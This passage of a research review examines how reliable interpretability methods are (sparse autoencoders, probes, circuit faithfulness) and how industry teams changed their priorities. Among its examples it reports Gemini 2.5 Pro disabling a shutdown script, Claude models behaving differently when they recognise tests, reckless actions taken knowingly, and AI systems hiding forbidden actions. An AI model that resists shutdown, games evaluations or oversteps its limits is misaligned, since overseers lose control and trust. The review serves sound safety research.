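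Méloux and colleagues tried this on BERT, an older language model, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. At each layer, they averaged BERT's activity over the sentence and trained a linear probe to predict whether it was positive or negative. Every layer beat random guessing with a large effect size, but no layer did significantly better than the 20 random copies. The effect sizes relative to those copies grew in the later layers, so BERT may have learned something about sentiment that this test was too weak to confirm.

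Some results pass the test. When the probes predicted parts of speech, BERT's middle layers still beat the random copies, though the effect sizes were much smaller than in the comparison with guessing. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's activity as it read their names, and the model's final layers clearly beat the random copies.

That last experiment kept the model's learned representations of words and randomised only the layers after them. It therefore measured what those layers add, whereas randomising every weight measures what training adds. Méloux and colleagues also allow shuffling the labels, but this only tests whether the activity contains any information about the label, and BERT's sentiment results would probably have passed that test. As with Rubinov's controllable core, whether a finding is significant can depend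 on the null model used.

Twenty copies are also too few if the test corrects for checking every layer. BERT has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction would require p below about 0.004 at each one, and the lowest p-value 20 copies can give is about 0.048. Researchers would need at least 239 copies. Making them takes little compute because random copies don't need training.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In separate versions, they froze the directions that features add to the reconstruction, froze the patterns that determine when each feature activates, or let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on how well a language model could explain their features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.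 They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted edits to the model.

The third version of the SAE could still have learned a good deal. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, but a direction can do that and still have a similarity of 0.6 with any target at right angles to its start. Even so, researchers can't use a score that barely changes when they restrict learning this much to show that a fully trained SAE has found the model's features.

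Better scores may be possible. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activity, using two collections of photographs. Only the paper's own matching scores and one called TAPAScore clearly separated the trained SAEs from the other two. These scores require images in which people have labelled the concepts.

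Other researchers have started to test their own claims against the random baseline. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports a method that uses an SAE to detect whether a model has been further trained on examples. When a random dictionary replaced the SAE's learned features, the signal was about as strong, although the two figures came from different measures of similarity. The method may well detect a real change in the model, but apparently it doesn't need learned features, though the control used only one random dictionary.

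### Networks with planted circuits

Researchers can also build networks that contain a known mechanism, then check whether a method finds it. LaLonde tested economists' methods in a similar way, but his known answer came from an experiment. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to build such networks. One is to compile a simple program into weights that carry it out exactly. The other is to train a conventional network while forcing it to follow a chosen explanation. The InterpBench collection uses both approaches, and according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), its networks have weights and activations close to those of naturally trained ones.

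*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines faithfulness, the usual score for a circuit. Researchers calculate it by replacing the signals from outside the circuit, often with activity from another prompt, and measuring how closely the output matches that of the intact network. Using InterpBench and four well-studied language-model tasks, Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of the same size to test whether the more faithful one also reproduced the network's answers more often on new prompts.

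When circuits that four automatic methods had found in language models were compared in pairs, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. In some of the InterpBench networks, a circuit scored higher than the planted mechanism although it reproduced less of the network's behaviour.

The replacement signals seem to be partly responsible, because they put the circuit in conditions that would never occur in the intact network. Geng and colleagues made pairs of circuits for a year-comparison task by editing a published circuit. Faithfulness misranked 4.4% of these pairs when the replacements came from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros. Restoring some of the network's normal signals reversed the ranking in 96 of 100 selected misranked pairs.

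Even the better circuit in each pair may not be the real mechanism. Geng and colleagues judged circuits by whether they reproduced the network's answers, and 85 circuits in the XOR network did so perfectly. Comparing circuits with the planted mechanisms in InterpBench would show which are real in those networks, but the planted mechanisms are small programs that may not resemble what a language model learns.

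A shared benchmark at least makes researchers compare methods on the same problems. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) sets four tasks on five models, including one trained to contain a known circuit. Researchers submit their results to public leaderboards, which score them on a private test set. The benchmark has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding where a model stores a variable, such as the position of the correct answer. On the second track, distributed alignment search did best, while SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons. Mueller and colleagues take the clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress.

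Results from later in 2025 are harder to interpret. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports a competition based on MIB, found that nonlinear methods were substantially better at locating variables. But Sutter and colleagues had shown that a flexible nonlinear map can score perfectly by doing the computation itself. MIB partly protects against this. For sentences about one person giving something to another, its private test set uses names and objects absent from the public data, and Sutter and colleagues' perfect-scoring map failed on unfamiliar names. A map that had learned a more general rule might still pass.

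### Data with planted features

Researchers can train SAEs on artificial activity generated from features they have chosen, instead of on activity from a language model. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space and made each example from about 20 of them. They trained four SAE designs, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time.

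When all 3,200 features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3, although it explained about two-thirds of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered only 43% and the other three designs 7% to 9%. All four still explained about 71% of the variance, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

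*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test, with 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies. For example, a feature for golden retrievers might be active only when the feature for dogs is. The score measures how accurately each SAE feature detects the planted feature it matches best, counting both misses and false alarms. The best SAE design scored 0.88 out of 1, while simple probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97.

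The score of 0.88 and the recovery rate of 7% can't be compared directly because they measure different things. The SAEs in the larger test had only 4,096 features, so they could match at most a quarter of the planted ones, and the 0.88 score ignores the features they missed. Planted features also overlap much more in 100 dimensions than in 768.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso intend their benchmark as a minimum standard. Every planted feature is a straight line in activation space, as SAEs assume, so an SAE design that fails the benchmark is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing is less informative, because nobody knows how many features a language model has, how much they overlap, or how else real activations differ from the artificial data.

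Planted features can also be used to check the field's other scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on language models. Two of its scores could fall as training continued, as if training made the SAE worse. Chanin also trained four similar SAE designs three times each, and only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the designs. Four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several other measures, a different design scored best in each of the three runs, so a researcher who ran the benchmark once could have reported an improvement that came from the random seed.

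Excluding measures of reconstruction, the most reliable score in the audit came from testing SAE features on 113 data sets, whereas an older version used five. More data helps when the problem is noise, as it does in brain imaging.

### Assumptions that single out the features

To make features identifiable, researchers need an assumption or a kind of data that rules out rival sets of features. Better scores do not do this. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes one method that does, the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from differences between paired texts.

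Suppose that changing a text's sentiment moves a model's activity by some multiple of (3, 1), and changing its topic moves it by some multiple of (1, 2). The directions (4, 3) and (2, −1) can describe the same activity, since half their sum is (3, 1) and half their difference is (1, 2). But when two texts differ only in sentiment or only in topic, we can describe the change with one of the original directions, but would need both of the alternative ones. A method that uses as few directions as possible for each change will therefore find (3, 1) and (1, 2). Locatello and colleagues used pairs of pictures in much the same way.

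A theorem guarantees that the method recovers the concepts that vary, though not their order or scale, if the pairs are suitably varied. But if sentiment and topic always changed together and by the same amount, every difference would be a multiple of (4, 3), and the method would report a single feature. Someone looking for a deception feature would therefore need pairs of texts that differ only in deception.

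A stricter design can also rule out some alternative solutions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did so well when features were equally common because it strictly limits how many can be active, which leaves fewer alternatives. Its advantage shrank when the features varied in frequency.

Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that the field should prioritise features that recur across training runs. This would make results easier to reproduce, but it doesn't replace an identification assumption, since principal component analysis also gives the same components every time.

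### Stating what a claim assumes

Researchers who can't remove an assumption can at least state it. Lin and Liu examined how often they do so in ten prominent papers, all read by one person. None of the papers had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a score, such as faithfulness, as sufficient support for a causal claim, and three more did so in part.

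Two other people then coded 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions. However, they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could easily have missed such a section in the body of a paper. They agreed on how fully the assumptions were disclosed for only 57% of the papers. Under the stricter rule for resolving disagreements, 19 of the 30 papers were counted as using a score in place of an argument for identification.

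All six SAE papers made this substitution, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu credit the earlier warnings about dormant paths for the difference. If they are right, a specific critique changed how people wrote about one method and had little influence on the others, though the samples are very small.

Their proposed rule has five parts. The abstract should state whether the paper makes a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that identifies the cause. The main text should list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each. For every important assumption, researchers should test it, show how much the result depends on it, or state what finding would count against it. They should also explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Someone who reports a circuit for choosing the right name in a sentence would have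 to list among the assumptions, for example, that the circuit includes every route by which the model makes that choice, and that patching did not activate a dormant route.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors may paste in boilerplate. Disclosure may also fail to stop selective reporting, which continued in economics after economists began to name their identification strategies. Disclosure mainly helps by giving critics a specific assumption to test.

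Joshi, Mueller and colleagues ask for something similar in different terms. A researcher should name the estimand, the interventions that would measure it, and the equivalence class that the evidence leaves open. Their example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusals from one layer | Someone can read refusal from that layer | The layer produces the refusal |
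| Changing the activity there makes the model refuse more often | The change affects refusal on the prompts tested | This is the only mechanism, or it will work on new kinds of attack |
| A change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt | That change would have worked in that case | The same change works for other prompts |

These rules prevent the common mistake of treating a working probe as evidence that the layer controls the behaviour. But they don't define what counts as a refusal, so two teams could follow them perfectly and still disagree because only one counted evasive answers.

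### Review after publication

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary peer review is too slow and too final for a field that changes so quickly. Its main example is two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of how small networks learn certain algebraic operations. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that they could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

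Lan and colleagues propose a public website where researchers could add replications, failed experiments and criticisms to a published finding. Guideline pages would collect evidence for and against particular practices, such as running a certain null control. Software would record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If someone refuted an assumption, the site would mark the claims that relied on it as doubtful and alert people following those claims.

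Much of this criticism already appears in blog comments and chat servers, where newcomers are unlikely to find it. Researchers also get little credit for checking one another's work, so Lan and colleagues suggest public profiles that list each person's reviews and replications. The website has no users yet, and the main uncertainty is whether enough people would contribute. In Lan and colleagues' example, an ordinary paper eventually resolved the conflict, so the argument for the website is that it might resolve such conflicts sooner and for more findings.

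### Advantages and disadvantages compared with the older fields

Most of these tests would be impossible in psychology or neuroscience. A psychologist can't build a person with a known amount of general intelligence to see whether factor analysis recovers it. In an open model, researchers can see every weight, make exact interventions and repeat them easily. Training one SAE on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single processor, while every extra participant in a brain imaging study needs expensive scanner time.

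These advantages are smaller for the largest models. Retraining one from a new random seed is very expensive, and outside researchers usually can't see the weights of a company's best systems. An exact intervention can also mislead, as the zeros in Geng and colleagues' experiments did.

Interpretability also lacks an agreed unit of explanation. Geneticists could agree on a strict threshold because they knew roughly how many independent variants they were testing. Interpretability researchers may describe a mechanism in terms of attention heads, connections, SAE features or directions, and the number of possible explanations depends on that choice. The published circuits that Geng and colleagues used ranged from 8 attention heads to 963 connections. InterpBench defines its circuits by their parts, so Geng and colleagues had to convert them into connections. They found that copying the listed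 connections could leave out some of what the circuit did. If researchers can't easily translate one circuit into another's terms, they will struggle to tell whether a replication has succeeded.

The models that interpretability researchers study also go out of date. Developers replace language models within months, and a correct explanation of an old model may not apply to its successor. Geneticists didn't have this problem when they retested candidate genes from the 1990s in 2019, because people still had the same genes. Mueller and colleagues accept that, at this pace, any benchmark's set of models will be incomplete. Their own set includes GPT-2 Small, a favourite subject of circuit research, which answered only 6% of their simple multiple-choice questions correctly, while three newer models got between 92% and 100%.

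Tests of methods last longer than findings about particular models. Few people now need to know which layer of ELMo best represents parts of speech, but the control tasks Hewitt and Liang designed for ELMo still work, with small changes, on models released years later.

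## How have interpretability researchers changed their priorities so far?

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, but both have turned towards problems with nearer practical uses. Google DeepMind is the clearest case, because its team published the experiment that helped change its mind and later explained its new approach at length. Disappointing practical results influenced this change more than identifiability critiques did, although doubts about whether a model has one true set of features helped persuade the team to look for a practical test.

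### The experiment on harmful intent

By early 2025 the Google DeepMind team had put a great deal of work into SAEs but had no good way to tell how well SAEs worked, since nobody knows a language model's true features. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described their attempt to get around this problem. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with hard problems, such as catching a deceptive model, they should already be competitive with simpler methods on some useful task.

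They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The simple method was a linear probe that used all the activity at one layer of the model, and the SAE method was a sparse probe limited to one or a few SAE features. They expected the linear probe to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. They thought the sparse probe might do better on unfamiliar prompts because it could fit fewer of these patterns.

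They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts given to Gemma 2 9B, a language model with about 9 billion parameters. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, wording meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, including new jailbreaks and new harmless prompts that looked harmful.

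Smith and colleagues scored the linear probe by the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. It scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. A sparse probe using about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar new prompts, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar set, where it was supposed to do better. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

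Part of the problem was that the SAEs had thrown away relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction of the activity, the probe's performance fell by 0.0018 on familiar prompts but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data set. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts did so by responding to question marks, since only the harmless prompts included questions. Smith and colleagues removed accidental differences like this before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too and so made the SAEs look slightly worse beside it. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could also expose such flaws.

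It is still unclear why the SAEs did worse, because the experiment could not distinguish between several possible explanations. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or the SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. The probe may also have been able to use features for accidental patterns as easily as features for real ones. Better SAEs might solve some of these problems but not others.

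Smith and colleagues found the result disheartening but would not have changed course because of it alone. Other researchers had also reported that SAEs did poorly at probing, at removing knowledge from models and at steering their behaviour. These studies were not all independent of the Google DeepMind experiment, since two of the five researchers on the study by Kantamneni and colleagues worked on both. There were also exceptions, such as Anthropic researchers' finding that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. On balance, the Google DeepMind team decided to cut back its basic research on SAEs while keeping them as a tool, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

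### Proxy tasks and simple methods

In December 2025 the team extended this reasoning to its whole programme. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a move away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Under the new approach, researchers start with a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then choose a proxy task that measures progress towards it on today's models. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and develop new methods only if those fail. They can still follow their curiosity for a limited time, often two weeks, but then they look for a task that would check what they think they have learned.

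In the main example, Anthropic researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that its rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. They then subtracted a steering vector, a direction in activation space that they had linked to this recognition, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had obtained the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

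The vector might also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but agrees that researchers have to check for it. Researchers who measure practical outcomes therefore still face the older question of what an intervention has changed.

In another example, the team did not use the model's internals. While solving a series of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown priority over everything else, the model always complied. The team accepts that much of this work is not mechanistic interpretability in the usual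 sense, but does not think the label matters.

Google DeepMind described reverse-engineering networks as one bet among several and did not ask everyone to stop. It wanted researchers to judge this work by its results on tasks, like any other approach.

### How much did identifiability matter?

Smith and colleagues raised a problem of identifiability in March 2025. They doubted that a model has a single true set of concepts for an SAE to find, and thought current SAEs were far from finding one even if it existed. Leask and colleagues had reached a similar view by comparing SAEs of different sizes. These doubts help explain why Smith and colleagues wanted a practical test. They had planned to treat a good result as a reason to keep improving SAEs, whether or not the features were unique. They cut back on SAE research because SAEs did badly on that test and on others like it.

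The three main reasons Google DeepMind gave in December were also mostly practical. AI models had become capable enough to show behaviour worth studying directly, ambitious work had made less progress than the team had hoped, and most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act as agents. The three reasons did not include the criticism that many explanations fit a network equally well.

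Doubts about the field's own scores had more influence. In 2024 the team judged SAEs by how accurately they could reconstruct a model's activity using few features. Looking back, the team could not say how much a smaller reconstruction error mattered, because nobody knew how small it had to be for an SAE to be useful.

Smith and colleagues had found a similar fault in the usual way of averaging explanation scores. Suppose an SAE has 990 features that are each active on 0.1% of words and have perfect explanations, and 10 features that are active on every word and that nobody can explain. The unweighted average score is 0.99, but weighting each feature by how often it is active lowers the average to about 0.09. The unweighted average makes the SAE look almost completely interpretable, although most of what is active at any moment is unexplained.

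### The case for full understanding

Some researchers think that giving up on full understanding is a mistake. Barez and colleagues summarise a 2025 defence of this position by Leo Gao, who argues that partial understanding cannot guarantee that a more advanced system is safe, because a dangerous mechanism could be in the part that nobody has examined. Gao also disputes the claim that ambitious work lacks feedback, arguing that researchers can start with loose tests of whether a circuit explains a behaviour, improve their methods until they pass, and then move to stricter tests.

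A related objection is that a score on a task can rise without anyone understanding the model better. Google DeepMind itself gives the example of a lie detector that might do very well on a benchmark by catching only models that openly write that they should lie, then miss a model that deceives people more carefully. Critics add that if every project has to beat simple methods on a task, only projects that improve a score will survive. A researcher who learned something true about a network but didn't do better than prompting would have to stop.

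Other critics think that researchers cannot predict the uses of basic science. Newton could not have listed the uses of mechanics before working out the theory, and a researcher who has to justify each project by its effects within ten years might never begin the most important ones. The Google DeepMind team concedes that these critics might be right, and its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. But the team argues that many interpretability researchers already prefer undirected research, so the next person to join the field would probably do more good on a practical problem. This argument depends on the current balance between undirected and practical work, which the team admits is hard to measure.

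The argument about hidden mechanisms is the hardest to answer with proxy tasks, because finding planted goals, however often, would not show that a model has no other goals. Ambitious methods cannot yet show this either, because, as Barez and colleagues warn, several explanations may fit all the evidence. Identifiability is therefore a bigger problem for the ambitious programme, which needs the true and complete explanation, than for a team that only needs a steering vector to work.

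Neither side has fully defined what it is looking for. Barez and colleagues treat the meaning of "mechanistic understanding" as an open question, and the survey described earlier found that few explainability papers formally define their central terms. Proxy tasks depend on definitions too. In the harmful intent experiment, Smith and colleagues classed as harmless any request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous prompt. Another team might reasonably count some of these requests as harmful and give the same probe a lower score.

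### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused on a long-term plan to break networks into understandable components and describe how they interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted substantially towards work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

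Lindsey begins with new needs, whereas Google DeepMind had put more weight on the failures of old methods. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To find out why, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

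Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one of the team's newer tools in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They used the method in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

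The method has some of the same weaknesses as SAEs. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true or clear descriptions, so the two copies could in principle settle on wording that allows accurate reconstruction but misleads a reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a description might include things not in the activation, and they checked their audit findings with independent methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents without it. This result is stronger evidence of usefulness than a plausible description, though Barez and colleagues cite another study in which a related tool gave such agents no clear benefit.

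Anthropic's safety assessments now also include evidence from inside the model. In its June 2026 system card, a report released alongside a new model, Anthropic described tests in which Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive while it was taking them. It would be hard to tell this from an honest mistake using only a record of the actions. However, the conclusion is only as reliable as the method for detecting that awareness, and such a method can respond to related ideas, such as the mere topic of rules.

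Anthropic's team has continued to do basic research. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that Claude can report on when asked and can change on request. *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes work on a new kind of SAE and calls SAEs a valuable tool. Google DeepMind noted in 2025 that Lindsey's group at Anthropic preferred to explore a model freely and use a measurable task mainly as a final check, so the two teams' shifts toward practical work always differed somewhat.

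### Six research programmes

University researchers have not settled on a single new programme. The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, who come from a dozen universities as well as companies and non-profit groups, divides current work into six orientations. Barez and colleagues based the ratings in the last two columns on judgement, not measurement.

| Orientation | Main aim | How researchers judge progress | Expected time to impact | Robustness to a deceptive model |
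|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Make models safer now, without full understanding | Results on proxy tasks | Short | Medium |
| Ambitious | Explain a network's computations completely | Whether explanations are faithful and predict its activity | Long | High |
| Developmental | Explain how abilities form during training | Whether measurable stages match new mechanisms | Long | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and control behaviour through training | Accurate forecasts and effective changes to training | Medium | Unknown |
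| Introspective | Get models to explain themselves | Whether self-reports match internal mechanisms | Medium | Low |
| Automated | Use AI to analyse networks at scale | Coverage, faithfulness and reliability | Short | Low |

The "high" rating for ambitious work describes what it could offer if it succeeded. Barez and colleagues say the work's results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings.

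The orientations overlap. Using a simple probe during training as an early warning of bad behaviour would combine the pragmatic and across-time orientations. Research on training can also prevent problems that others would try to detect later. In one study, researchers filtered dangerous biological information out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still resisted learning it after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about biological threats.

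Introspective methods are easy to use, because anyone can ask a model to explain itself. But the explanation may be convincing but false, or may hide the real reasons for the model's behaviour, so a model's denial doesn't show that it has no hidden goal. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using self-reports to suggest ideas that other methods then test.

Barez and colleagues are cautious about whether any of this has made AI safer. They write that many studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms leads to a safer system, and that this assumption is "largely untested". Researchers have used internal activity to detect deliberately planted deceptive behaviour that ordinary tests missed. But prompting often controls models better than methods that intervene on their internals, and steering vectors often work less well when the task changes slightly. Barez and colleagues conclude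 that interpretability should be one safeguard among several.

### Has the field reorganised?

The clearest change is that both company teams now spend more of their time on questions about particular behaviours, such as why a model resisted shutdown or whether it detected that it was being tested, and less on breaking a whole network into its true parts.

Researchers also have new infrastructure, including models with planted goals to practise on and shared benchmarks for comparing methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and trained versions of their tool for popular open models. But Barez and colleagues still count the lack of standard evaluation and safety benchmarks among the field's most pressing problems.

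There is less evidence that the field has adopted new rules. The disclosure requirements described earlier are still proposals, and Google DeepMind's advice to try simple methods first is one team's policy. Genetics went further when its journals began to expect replication.

The evidence is weakest for ordinary papers. No count like those in brain imaging shows whether interpretability papers test simple baselines or random networks more often than before 2025, and the survey of explainability papers was done too early to capture the shift. A change of direction by two prominent teams doesn't show that most researchers have changed theirs.

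The effect of the critiques is also hard to separate from the effect of better AI. Google DeepMind cut back its SAE research after SAEs lost to simpler methods, which is good evidence that those results mattered. But the Google DeepMind and Anthropic teams both say that more capable models also gave them new problems to work on, and Anthropic's team might have turned to investigating real incidents even if its older methods had been sound.
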